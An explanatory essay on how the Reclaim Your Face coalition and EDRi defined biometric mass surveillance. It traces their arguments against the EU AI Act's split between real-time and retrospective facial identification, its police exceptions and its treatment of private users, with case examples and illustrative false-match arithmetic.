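# How Reclaim Your Face defined biometric mass surveillance: real-time use, retrospective use and public spaces

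## What the campaign meant by biometric mass surveillance

Reclaim Your Face is a coalition of European civil society groups that campaigned for an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance. Biometric data are measurements of the body or behaviour that can single a person out, such as the geometry of a face, a fingerprint or a way of walking. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association of digital rights groups, coordinated the coalition. Twelve organisations from EDRi's network launched the campaign on 12 November 2020, according to EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020). The campaign's central term predates it, as EDRi had made its own case for a ban six months earlier.

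The coalition's main instrument was a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition to which the European Commission, the EU's executive, must respond if a million people sign it, with minimum numbers in at least seven member states. The organisers applied in October 2020 but had to amend their text because they had asked for infringement proceedings and research as well as new legislation. An initiative can ask only for new legislation, as the Commission explained in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021). The Commission registered the amended version on 7 January 2021. Signing opened on 17 February 2021 and closed, after an extension for the pandemic, on 1 August 2022. The final count was almost 80,000, about 8 per cent of the target, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022). By then the coalition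 had 76 member organisations. It said that it had refused to buy targeted advertising on social media, which all six initiatives that had reached a million signatures had used.

In April 2021, while the coalition was still collecting signatures, the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act. Article 5(1)(d) of the draft prohibited remote biometric identification, meaning identification of people at a distance, only when it was done in real time, for law enforcement, and in a publicly accessible space. The wording appears in *Facial Recognition* (2021), a compilation of the draft's provisions for a workshop that Professor Theodore Christakis organised. "Real-time" meant that capture, comparison and identification followed one another without significant delay, so the ban did not cover searches of older footage. Nor did it cover a supermarket or town council that ran the same cameras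 for its own purposes. Publicly accessible spaces were physical places open to the public, whoever owned them, which excluded homes, offices and everything online. The draft also allowed police three exceptions.

The Council of the EU, made up of the member states' ministers, agreed its position in December 2022. Aleksander Mitka's article on the Act dates the institutions' final agreement to December 2023. According to EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), the 2024 Act kept an in-principle ban on live identification by police in public spaces, again with three exceptions, and placed extra rules on retrospective identification but did not ban it.

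### From stored template to match

Facial identification requires an existing database of templates, which are numerical representations of faces. The database may be as small as a police watchlist or as large as a national identity register. A camera captures the face of someone in view, who doesn't have to do anything else to be identified. Software then converts the image into a template and compares it with the stored ones. If one is similar enough, the system reports a match, and the operator learns who the person is, or at least which entry in the database the person resembles.

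Verification only checks whether people are who they claim to be. The software compares the new image with a single stored template, the person's own, which can stay on a phone or in a passport chip. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide for lawmakers, uses the engineering terms 1:1 matching for verification and 1:n matching for identification, where n is the number of people in the database. EDRi also warned that some vendors sell identification systems as verification or "authentication". It considered this a marketing tactic, because people generally regard verification as less risky.

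EDRi also noted that misidentification becomes more likely as the database grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each comparison with a stranger's template has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match, and that the comparisons are independent. With 10,000 templates, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1 per cent for each passer-by, so a station with 50,000 passers-by a day would produce about 500 false alerts. Any system that searches a list has this problem, unlike a phone that checks one face.

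### Five versions of the definition

*Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020), EDRi's position paper of 13 May 2020, defined mass surveillance as monitoring that is not targeted at a specific individual. It took this definition from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which nearly all European states belong. The paper called for a permanent stop to all biometric processing in public spaces that leads, or could lead, to mass surveillance.

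EDRi's explainer *Biometric Mass Surveillance* and the amended citizens' initiative both introduced new wording in December 2020. The coalition reproduced the initiative and its annex in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*. The campaign's website gave its own definition in Reclaim Your Face's *Secretive. Unlawful. Inhumane*. Two 2024 texts on the finished Act, EDRi's guide and Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, described the term as an "umbrella" for different methods.

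| Text | Core of the definition | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Jakubowska and Naranjo, May 2020 | Processing of personal data "not performed in a 'targeted' way against a specific individual" | Defines mass surveillance of any kind; the ban it supports concerns biometric data in public spaces |
| EDRi, December 2020 | "Indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" collection, processing or storage of biometric data | Large scale; passers-by lack control or knowledge; public spaces, including online |
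| Reclaim Your Face, citizens' initiative | "Indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics" that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance | Covers public and private users; the annex names public spaces, including online |
| Reclaim Your Face, website | Monitoring, tracking or other processing of biometric data "in an indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted manner" | No condition of place or scale |
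| EDRi, 2024 | Using biometric data to surveil people "in an untargeted or arbitrarily-targeted way" | No condition of place or scale |

The explainer is the strictest of the five. EDRi listed three features in one sentence, which seems to require all of them: the system handles biometric data indiscriminately or with arbitrary targeting, it does so on a large scale, and passers-by neither control it nor know about it. The later core wording omits scale and passers-by's lack of knowledge. The website mentions "large imbalances of power", though not quite as part of the definition. The coalition wrote there that biometric processing violates rights when someone uses it to scan everyone in public or uses it where such imbalances exist, but it called only the scanning "a form of mass surveillance".

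The website's main addition to the May 2020 wording is "arbitrarily targeted". Under the earlier wording, an operator could easily answer the charge of mass surveillance by naming the person it was watching. That answer fails under the website's wording, because the coalition also counted facial recognition aimed "against individuals in an arbitrary way" as mass surveillance. None of the five texts defines "arbitrary". The closest they come is a remark by Jakubowska and Naranjo that even targeted surveillance requires a lawful interest in the individual and reasonable suspicion. On that reading, targeting is arbitrary when the watcher has no such suspicion. The European Commission seems to have given the phrase little weight, since its paraphrase of the initiative mentioned only "indiscriminate uses".

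The explainer illustrates the phrase with three examples. In 2019 Belgian police ran live facial recognition at Brussels airport and compared every visitor with a watchlist, which is clearly indiscriminate. In Slovenia in 2020, EDRi says, police combined facial recognition with social media surveillance to target anyone who attended a legitimate protest. Here the police did single people out, and the objection is to their reason for doing so. In 2019 the Italian town of Como installed a system to detect "loitering" in an area that included the green spaces where hundreds of migrants had earlier been stranded after Switzerland turned them away. EDRi called all three biometric mass surveillance without saying which half of the phrase applied to each.

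Como is also odd because detecting loitering does not require a name or a watchlist. It still counts as biometric mass surveillance because Jakubowska and Naranjo used "identification" for any processing that distinguishes one person from others, and declined to separate identification from detection. They were following guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The campaign's term was therefore always wider than the AI Act's "remote biometric identification", which requires comparing people with a reference database.

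### The many-to-many argument

A police force looking for one wanted man with a camera in a station would say that its search is targeted. EDRi held that it cannot be. The argument runs through both the 2020 paper and the 2023 guide, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The camera's operator does not know whether the wanted man will appear, or which face is his. The system therefore has to capture and compare the face of everyone who comes into view.
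2. Comparing a face means processing biometric data, even if the system discards the data of everyone who does not match.
3. Almost none of these people are under suspicion, and they can refuse only by staying away from the station.
4. Surveillance is targeted only when the watcher directs it at a specific individual, for a reason that concerns that individual.
5. So the search is untargeted, whoever the police are looking for, and untargeted surveillance is mass surveillance.

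This is why EDRi wanted to replace the usual label, 1:n, with n:n, or many-to-many. The new label is slightly inaccurate, because a search for one person compares many faces with one template. But the argument depends only on the first "many", the crowd.

The factual part is hard to dispute, and the Commission did not dispute it. Its draft defined remote identification as working without prior knowledge of whether "the targeted person" would be present. The Commission and EDRi disagreed about what "targeted" meant. The Commission considered a search targeted if it was looking for a particular person, and its draft tried to control such searches by limiting their time, place and database contents. EDRi judged whether a search was targeted by whose data the system reads. Neither use of the word is mistaken, but EDRi's better reflects who is harmed. In its own recitals, the Commission justified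 the ban by citing an effect on "a large part of the population" and a "feeling of constant surveillance", and these hardly concern the person being sought compared with everyone else in the crowd.

EDRi argued that people who believe they are being watched change what they do, whatever happens to the data afterwards. On this view, even a template that exists for half a second and is never seen by an officer can affect behaviour, though a defender of the cameras could call it a small intrusion. The evidence for this in EDRi's papers is thin. Jakubowska and Naranjo quoted a 1983 judgment in which the German Constitutional Court reasoned that citizens who expect the state to record their attendance at a meeting may stay at home. The initiative's annex cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Europeans opposed sharing their face data with authorities. The court's assumption about how people behave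 and the survey of attitudes make the deterrent effect plausible, but neither measured anyone's behaviour near a camera.

Showing that a practice is mass surveillance does not by itself rule out exceptions to a ban. For that, Jakubowska and Naranjo relied on a rule in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that makes a measure unlawful, whatever its purpose, if it damages the "essence" of a right. The EU's Court of Justice had applied the rule in *Schrems* (2015) to laws that gave authorities general access to the content of people's communications. Jakubowska and Naranjo held that the indiscriminate collection of biometric data does the same kind of damage. But they noted in a footnote that in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the same court had found that the mass retention of metadata (who contacted whom, and when) left the essence of privacy intact. Their argument therefore depends largely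 on whether scanning faces in a square is more like reading people's communications or more like retaining metadata. If it is more like retaining metadata, courts would have to weigh each use against its purpose, and the Commission's exceptions could be lawful.

### How far away is "remote"?

The many-to-many argument applies to cameras over a crowd but not to a fingerprint reader on a door. The AI Act's drafters marked that difference with the word "remote", and EDRi defended the word against critics while admitting that no specific distance makes a system remote. Distance alone would be a poor guide anyway, because fingerprinting used to require contact and a good photograph is now sometimes enough.

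EDRi described remoteness as a combination of physical distance and potential knowledge. Under its proposed legal text, a system works "at a distance" if it is far enough away to scan several people in its field of view, so that it could identify one or more of them without their knowing. Because the second condition follows from the first, the test depends almost entirely on whether the system can scan several people. EDRi said explicitly that a system still counts as remote if there are warning notices or if people enrolled in advance. It also wanted the definition to cover any system "capable of" remote identification, so that a vendor could not avoid it by declaring some other purpose.

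The final Act instead contains the phrase "without their active involvement". AlgorithmWatch, a campaign partner, published a statement in which civil society groups asked the Commission to rule out, in particular, a reading that would let police put up posters and then treat everyone who walks past them as actively involved. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in January 2025 that EDRi was among the signatories.

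### Phones, airports and a lie detector

Every EDRi text that mentions unlocking a phone excludes it from the ban. The phone compares its owner with their stored template, and the owner can use a PIN instead.

EDRi's airport example has two versions, which differ in how many people are scanned and therefore in whether they can consent. In both, a traveller enrols for facial recognition on a laptop at home. In the first, she walks up to a kiosk, which scans her alone and lets her through. This is identification, since the kiosk may have to find her among everyone who enrolled, but it is not remote, and EDRi accepted it provided that it complied with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. In the second, cameras on the ceiling flag anyone who did not enrol. EDRi called this mass surveillance because the system scans everybody in the building, including people who never agreed to it.

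In 2019 the regional authority planned a year's trial of facial recognition to manage entry to the Ampère high school in Marseille, based on the consent of pupils and parents. Jakubowska and Naranjo placed the trial "firmly within the scope" of the ban, although it looks much like the kiosk. They argued that pupils must attend school, that they cannot freely refuse an authority with power over them, and that identity badges would have been enough.

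iBorderCtrl is further still from the ceiling cameras. This was a set of research projects, with EU funding, at the Hungarian, Greek and Latvian borders, and one of them analysed travellers' biometric data automatically to predict whether they were lying. No real travellers took part in the Greek pilots, and the project ended in August 2019. Jakubowska and Naranjo conceded that such a system would not process the data of passers-by indiscriminately. They counted it as mass surveillance all the same, because it was not aimed at specific individuals of lawful interest, and because it relied on watching people, mostly marginalised ones, who were in no position to object. By the explainer's three features, published seven months later, it would probably fail: a traveller answering questions at a border knows that something is examining her, and she is not a passer-by. The looser wording on the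 website does cover it, if "arbitrarily targeted" means targeted without individual suspicion.

Nearly all these verdicts fit a definition in which biometric processing is mass surveillance when the people subjected to it are neither under individual suspicion nor free to refuse. The phone's owner and the traveller at the kiosk can refuse, while the crowd under the ceiling cameras, the pupils in Marseille and the traveller facing a lie detector cannot, and nobody suspects them of anything in particular. However, neither EDRi nor the coalition put it this way, and the definition does not require that many people be affected. A police officer who takes one migrant's fingerprint without cause would meet it. EDRi came close to accepting that result in 2023, when it wrote that identification also becomes biometric mass surveillance when authorities use it disproportionately against groups such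 as migrants. The many-to-many argument does not apply to the fingerprint case, since the officer scans only one person, so the objection has to rest on coercion and discrimination.

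## Why the campaign rejected the line between real-time and retrospective identification

The AI Act separates live from retrospective identification by whether there is a "significant delay" between filming a person and identifying them. Live systems use live or near-live material. Retrospective systems, which the Act calls "post", use material that existed before the system was run on the people in it. Recital 8 of the Commission's 2021 draft, reprinted in *Facial Recognition*, makes this distinction, and the final wording, on the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, is nearly identical. Both versions add that operators cannot escape the rules on live use "by providing for minor delays", so a police force that holds back each frame for thirty seconds is still identifying people in real time.

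Neither version fixes the point at which a minor delay becomes a significant one. The legal scholar Ni Loideain (2021) raised this question soon after the draft appeared, and pointed out that the definition of "post" didn't help because it covered whatever was not real-time. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, found that the final Act still did not define a significant delay, leaving it open to case-by-case assessment. FPF, a privacy think tank, likewise treats the length of the delay as a question of fact, and notes that one device may be able to perform both kinds of identification. The classification therefore depends on how a camera is used in each case, and somebody may have to establish afterwards how long the operator waited.

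In recital 18 of the draft, the Commission explained why it treated live use as worse. Some of its reasons, such as the feeling of constant surveillance and the effect on freedom of assembly, could apply just as well to stored footage. The reasons specific to live use are the "immediacy of the impact" and the limited opportunity for "further checks or corrections". If a live system wrongly flags a woman on a platform, officers may stop her within a minute because of one alert. An analyst who gets the same wrong match from last week's video has time to look at the picture again or find out where she was that day. The European Commission's *Recital 32* page shows that the legislators kept this reasoning in the final Act.

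### EDRi's objections

In its 2023 guide for lawmakers, EDRi replied that the distinction mostly reflects how someone has set up the system. The same software can compare the same faces with the same list as the video comes in or a month later. EDRi saw "no salient difference" in human rights terms. But a technical difference may well have consequences for rights, so EDRi's case depends on what it said about those consequences.

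The campaign put most weight on deterrence. People thinking of joining a protest or meeting a journalist fear being identified, and they may fear it just as much if the identification could come next month. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, took a similar view in June 2021. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* warned that retrospective identification at a political protest would probably have "a significant chilling effect". They also found it unclear how a delay could reduce the harm when a mass identification system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. EDRi presented the opinion as support for its own case in *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*. This is fair with regard to the remedy, because the authorities wanted a general ban on automated recognition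 of people in publicly accessible spaces. But they were more careful about timing, writing that intrusiveness "does not always depend" on identification in real time, which allows that it sometimes does.

EDRi answered that extra time for review does not give anyone their anonymity back. Jakubowska, Maryam and Mahmoudi made the same argument for EDRi and Amnesty International in 2023, in *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight*. They are right about anonymity, but this doesn't answer the Commission's point, which was about mistakes. EDRi and six other groups went further in *Prohibit all Remote Biometric Identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces*, writing that extra time had been shown to make the risks worse, but they did not explain how.

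The guide comes closest to explaining this rejection in its discussion of stored footage. With enough footage, a searcher can reconstruct where a person went, what she did and whom she met over weeks, months or even years. Tracol adds that police could search footage of a protest from several years ago because someone who was there has since become a political opponent. A live system would have identified her only if she had been on the watchlist that day.

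Police can also use both methods on the same person. Tracol recounts *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which the Moscow police had identified a man with facial recognition and later located and arrested him in the metro. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life. But it required the strongest justification for live recognition, which put it closer to the Commission than to EDRi on this point.

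CDT Europe, the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the distinction arbitrary in *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023), because police could evade limits on real-time identification by stockpiling images of faces from untargeted scanning and identifying the people in them later. The rule on minor delays would not cover this, because the delay would be long.

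EDRi also described retrospective use as "far more common". Tracol lists 16 member states whose police check footage after an incident. In Austria, 581 searches had identified 83 suspects. Dutch police deleted 218,000 photographs in July 2021 that should not have been in their facial recognition database, which still held more than 2.65 million at the end of the year. A ban on live use therefore leaves most existing use untouched. However, the Austrian and Dutch systems compare images from surveillance cameras with photographs in police files to name a suspect. Such a search can involve a single face from the scene, which is very different from scanning a crowd.

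### A month at one station

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, one station camera films 50,000 passers-by a day, or 1.5 million passages in a 30-day month. In the live case, police compare everyone with a watchlist of 200 people, and the system discards the faces that do not match. In the retrospective case, the station stores the month's video and police later search it for one face. As in the earlier example, each comparison with a stranger has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match.

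| | Live, 200 faces on the watchlist | Retrospective, one face |
|---|---|---|
| Passages scanned | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Comparisons | 300 million | 1.5 million |
| Expected false matches | About 300 | One or two |
| What police learn | That a listed person is passing, in time to stop them | Each time one person passed that month, and who was walking alongside |
| Whom they can look for | People already on the list | Anyone, including people who became of interest later |

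The crowd is the same in both columns, so the many-to-many argument applies to both. If the police had run the live system for only one day, it would have scanned one-thirtieth as many passages as the retrospective search.

The gap between 300 false matches in the live case and one or two in the retrospective case comes entirely from the length of the list, although it seems to favour the Commission. A search of the stored video for the same 200 faces would also produce 300 false matches. Police would have longer to check them, whereas any of the ten false matches a day in the live case could end with officers stopping the wrong person.

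For the 200 people on the watchlist, live use may reveal as much as a retrospective search, because a system that logs its matches builds up the same record of their movements. The difference is large for everyone else, because the live system keeps nothing about them, while anyone with a commuter's photograph and access to the stored video can work out her habits over a month. EDRi's argument about reconstructed lives is therefore strong, but it is an argument about storage. If the station deleted its video after a day, most of this danger would go. One camera also can't show where she went after leaving the station, so the long histories that EDRi described require footage from many places.

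### One crime, one suspect

The campaign's position is hardest to defend when police are looking for one suspect in the footage of one crime. Jakubowska and colleagues opened their article with such a case. After a burglary at a French logistics company in 2019, police ran facial recognition on the security footage, using a government database of 8 million facial images. The system listed 200 possible suspects. The police picked out "Mr H" from the list, and a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison although no physical evidence connected him to the burglary. The court also refused to let his lawyer find out how the system had compiled the list.

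The case is a good answer to the claim that extra time leads to proper checks, because the police had plenty of time and the prosecution still depended on the match. One case can't show how often extra time does help, though. The case is a less convincing example of mass surveillance. The problems were the weight the court gave to the match and the secrecy around it, and nothing in the account suggests that the software scanned a crowd at the scene. The bystanders whose faces it searched were the people in the database. At the invented error rate above, comparing any face with those of 8 million strangers would produce about eight false matches.

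Other searches for one suspect do involve a crowd. If there is a robbery outside the station at noon, police might use a photograph of the suspect to check whether he passed the camera within the hour. The software would also have to scan the faces of the roughly 2,000 other people who did, so EDRi's objection to scanning a crowd still holds. But an hour of video can't expose months of anybody's life, and a search that people knew was limited to one hour around a robbery seems unlikely to keep them away from a protest. Most courts would want to weigh the remaining harm, a brief intrusion on 2,000 people, against the crime.

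EDRi wanted no exceptions at all, and compared any exception, however small, to a hole in a bucket. The best defence of this position is that once the archive and the software are in place, only the police's own restraint, or someone checking on them, keeps a search to one hour.

CDT Europe proposed distinguishing between untargeted and targeted scans instead. A scan is untargeted when the software checks all the faces in a video for matches, and targeted when a human first selects one person and the system compares only that face with a database. Timing makes no difference, so identifying everyone who passed a camera the day before is untargeted. CDT Europe wanted to ban police from untargeted scanning. For targeted scans, police would need a court's permission and good reasons to believe that the person had committed a serious crime. A match could never be the sole basis for an arrest,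 and the defence would receive the reference photograph, the system's settings and the other matches it returned.

Under these rules the search that led to Mr H would count as targeted, but his lawyer would have got the information that the court withheld. Both searches at the station would apparently be untargeted, since the software scans the whole crowd, though CDT Europe did not discuss searching a crowd for one known face. CDT Europe's distinction between targeted and untargeted scans fits the many-to-many argument better than EDRi's total ban does, because it prohibits scans of a crowd and lets a judge decide on the others. But police could still identify everyone on a march, one face at a time, by repeating enough targeted scans. CDT Europe partly conceded this weakness when it warned that police could use a targeted scan to identify the leader of a protest.

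### What the final Act requires

The European Parliament partly agreed with EDRi. In the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, it wanted to ban live identification in publicly accessible spaces without exceptions, while the Council stayed close to the Commission's draft, as *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement* describes. Parliament also wanted to ban the retrospective analysis of footage from such spaces, unless police had a judge's prior authorisation and the analysis was strictly necessary for a targeted search connected with a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

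The negotiators kept the idea of a targeted search but dropped much of the rest. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* described the December 2023 deal as limiting retrospective searches to people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. The word "serious" does not appear in the resulting rule, Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives in full. It refers to any "criminal offence", and its main conditions are these:

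- Police searching for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. It may come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review.
- They need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", if they base it on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.
- If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search.
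- They may not use the system in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence or the search for a specific missing person.
- They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match.

Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas, in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), note that police must normally have authorisation before they start live identification. They may start first and ask for authorisation within 24 hours only if there is an emergency. For retrospective identification, they can ask after starting even without an emergency.

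The exemption for initial identification seems to fit the burglary case, in which police had a crime, video of an unknown man and a database to search. The search that Jakubowska and colleagues used as a warning would therefore probably need no authorisation. The ban on untargeted use is also weaker than CDT Europe's. If a link to one offence is enough to make a search targeted, police could scan a month of commuters for one suspect, provided they could show that this was strictly necessary. Recital 95 (European Commission, *Recital 95*) is stricter. It calls for limits on the people sought, the place and the period, and for a "closed data set of legally acquired video footage", and it warns against using retrospective searches to get round the ban on live use. That would rule out the cruder forms of stockpiling, but a recital only guides interpretation.

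None of these conditions applies yet. In its 2024 guide, EDRi expected them to start around the middle of 2026 and believed that retrospective police use was "de-facto banned" until member states had updated their laws. Article 26(10) does not require such updates, so the argument would have to rest on the Law Enforcement Directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since moved the start date of the rules for this kind of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. Public authorities whose systems are already in service by then have until 2 August 2030, unless the design of those systems changes significantly. The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025.

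### Pride in Budapest

An early test of the distinction came in Hungary, where parliament voted in March 2025 to ban assemblies that breach the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, which in practice meant Pride marches. Attending one became a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the law allowed police to use facial recognition to identify those who attended. Tracol counts Hungary among the states whose police search footage after an event, and puts the country's stock of face photographs at 30 million, about three for every inhabitant.

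Live identification of the marchers at Budapest Pride on 28 June 2025 would have broken the AI Act's ban, which had applied for almost five months. Attending a march is not one of the serious crimes for which the Act permits live searches. If the police had filmed the march and searched the video a week later, the ban would not have covered the search, and Article 26(10) did not yet apply. Only other laws would have restricted it, chiefly the Law Enforcement Directive and the marchers' fundamental rights. Someone deciding whether to go faced the same possible fine in either case, which matches EDRi's argument about deterrence. Tens of thousands of people marched, but nobody knows how many stayed at home.

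If an officer photographs the crowd and receives names ten minutes later, the classification is less clear. The sensible reading is still real-time use, since the people are still there and the police can act on the spot. The Commission treated live use as worse because it allows immediate action. But a government could argue that ten minutes is a significant delay, and the Act does not define "significant" in minutes.

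Once Article 26(10) applies, much will depend on whether a petty offence counts as a "criminal offence". If it does not, the Act forbids the police from running facial recognition on video of a march merely to find out who attended, because that use has no link to any crime. If a court decided that it does, the exemption for initial identification might allow the police to name every marcher without seeking authorisation, because being visible in the video is an objective fact directly linked to the offence.

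## Why the campaign opposed a ban that covered only law enforcement

The Commission proposed a ban for law enforcement alone, relying on the fact that police and private companies such as supermarkets are subject to different data protection laws when they scan faces. European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* describes a workshop held five days after the draft appeared, whose participants included officials from three Commission departments. They agreed that the ban would not stop a retailer from scanning faces to reduce theft, a stadium from doing so to turn away banned fans, or a council from doing so to speed up entry to a venue. In their view, existing law already regulated these uses, and the Commission had chosen to concentrate on the most dangerous one.

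Shops and councils come under the GDPR. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify people, with exceptions that include consent and substantial public interest. The police come under the Law Enforcement Directive, whose Article 10 allows the same processing "only where strictly necessary", with safeguards and normally with a basis in EU or national law. So a shop has to find an exception to a prohibition, while a police force has to show necessity under a law that its own government may have drafted. EDRi also considered the police rules weaker, and complained in its 2023 guide that the directive contained no clear prohibition, although police use carried the greater risks.

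Some people at the workshop thought the directive already ruled out live police use in principle. Even so, the draft required the police to get permission from a court or an independent authority before switching a system on, which the directive did not.

### Consent to a street

The coalition disputed the assumption that the GDPR adequately controlled users other than law enforcement. Someone crossing a square undergoes the same scan whether the camera belongs to the police, the council or a shopping centre, and the many-to-many argument applies equally to all three.

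Operators often claimed that people had consented to being scanned. EDRi replied that this consent is coerced, because anyone who wants or needs to enter a public space has to accept the scan. A French court had reasoned similarly in February 2020, when it ruled against the Marseille school trial and a parallel trial at a second school. It found that the pupils' consent did not meet the GDPR's requirements and that the schools could have controlled entry by less intrusive means.

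This argument is nearly conclusive for a street. It is weaker for a supermarket, since a shopper who dislikes the cameras may have another supermarket nearby. But consent fails there too, because the camera measures her face before anyone can ask her. Public interest is harder to dismiss as a justification, because a legislature can declare one in law. EDRi argued in 2024 that no public interest could ever be substantial enough, but that is a conclusion about proportionality, and a court could disagree.

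The campaign also complained about enforcement. In April 2021, three weeks before the draft appeared, 52 organisations wrote to the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders. Their letter, Statewatch's *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), blamed "misuses of consent" and weak enforcement for the spread of these systems. Campaigners had to find each system, investigate it and file a complaint after the cameras were already running. They succeeded in Como, which took its system down, but Turin later introduced the same use.

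Regulators would still have to enforce a new ban, but their task would be simpler. They would only have to establish that the system was there, and would no longer have to examine whether the operator's consent forms or security reasons fitted an exception.

Police can also end up using private systems. The draft covered private companies only where the state had given them law enforcement powers, so it did not cover a company that collected faces on its own account. The best-known example is Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from images on the internet. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument that other parties' interest in fighting crime gave Clearview a lawful basis for processing biometric data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Italian authority found that Clearview had breached the principles of fairness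 and transparency, and both authorities imposed large fines.

These decisions give the Commission's position some support, since the GDPR applied to a private company that cited crime as a justification. They are also consistent with the coalition's complaint, because the regulators acted only after the database existed. They concern photographs taken from the web, so they don't settle what a shop may do with its own cameras. EDRi had asked for bans on untargeted scraping of faces and on police use of private biometric databases. Of the two, the final Act contains only the ban on scraping.

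### The letter of May 2022

On 10 May 2022, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and 52 other organisations sent members of the European Parliament an open letter under the Reclaim Your Face name (ARTICLE 19, 2022). They asked that the draft's ban on remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces bind private as well as public users, cover retrospective as well as live use, and have no exceptions.

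The signatories argued that the draft had so many exceptions that it "practically provides a legal basis" for practices that data protection law already prohibited. This overstated the draft's legal effect. European Law Blog quotes a recital in which the Commission wrote that the draft was not intended to provide a legal basis for police processing, so a government that wanted to use an exception would have to pass its own law. The signatories' argument is stronger if they meant that an EU-approved list of permitted uses would encourage governments to pass such laws.

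### Did the Act already ban everyone else?

EDRi described the legal position of users other than the police very differently before and after the negotiations. In January 2023, it warned that a ban covering only the police would leave people open to surveillance by councils, supermarket owners and university administrators. In May 2024, when such a ban was about to become law, it told campaigners that live or retrospective use by anyone other than the police was "considered already prohibited by the AI Act".

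EDRi inferred from recital 39 that the GDPR's exceptions can never justify remote biometric identification outside law enforcement. The recital notes that national regulators have already issued "prohibition decisions" against such use.

The recital does not establish a ban on live use by actors other than the police. It reports that regulators have prohibited some uses, but they may allow others. A regulator's decision against one operator does not bind other operators, and a recital can't add a prohibition that the articles leave out. EDRi itself introduced the recital by stating that the Act "does not ban" live use by these actors.

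The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions also count against EDRi's reading. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that they exempt organisations that use these systems to detect crime on their own behalf from the ban, and apply the rules for high-risk systems instead. Detailed rules for a shop would make little sense if the Act made such use illegal in every case. Under the guidelines, where a country treats the search for missing people as an administrative matter, the GDPR applies instead of the ban. That suggests the Commission thinks such a search could be lawful.

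None of this makes a shop's cameras lawful, because a system can comply with every high-risk rule in the AI Act and still breach the GDPR, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Campaigners can cite Recital 39 as a sign that the legislators knew of the regulators' strict decisions and did not object. On that more modest reading, EDRi's two positions are compatible, because the AI Act does not stop the supermarket but the GDPR probably does, once a regulator acts. The coalition had wanted an explicit ban to avoid that delay.

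### The police exceptions

The final Act lets member states authorise live identification by police in publicly accessible spaces for three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
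- locating or identifying a suspect in an offence on the Act's list, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking and environmental crime. The 2021 draft had set the threshold at three years and covered 32 categories of offence. Under the final Act, police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and limit its use in time and place. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

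Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University London, defended this approach in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use* while the draft was under negotiation. He accepted most of the campaign's worries, including wrongful arrests, discriminatory use and streets full of cameras that police could use for live identification. But he argued that a state may restrict a fundamental right for a clear and legitimate purpose, such as finding a missing person, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and a court or independent body checks it. The draft required the police to justify their use of the technology and get permission first. He thought a total ban would give up these benefits for little gain, because companies already collect personal data on a huge scale and police in many places can already obtain CCTV footage without a warrant.

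The argument about missing people is difficult to answer. If an abducted child may be in a station, most people would accept scanning everyone there for an hour. The comparison with companies is much less persuasive, since widespread data collection by advertisers is no reason to let the police add to it.

EDRi answered that the police can use an exception only if the system is already in place. Nobody can install cameras, connect them to a watchlist and train staff in the hour after a child disappears, and a system that can find one child in a crowd can find anyone else in it. Gikay's point about CCTV actually supports EDRi's argument, because where cameras are already installed, moving to mass identification takes little more than software and permission. It also shows the limits of a total ban on live use, which would leave the cameras in place.

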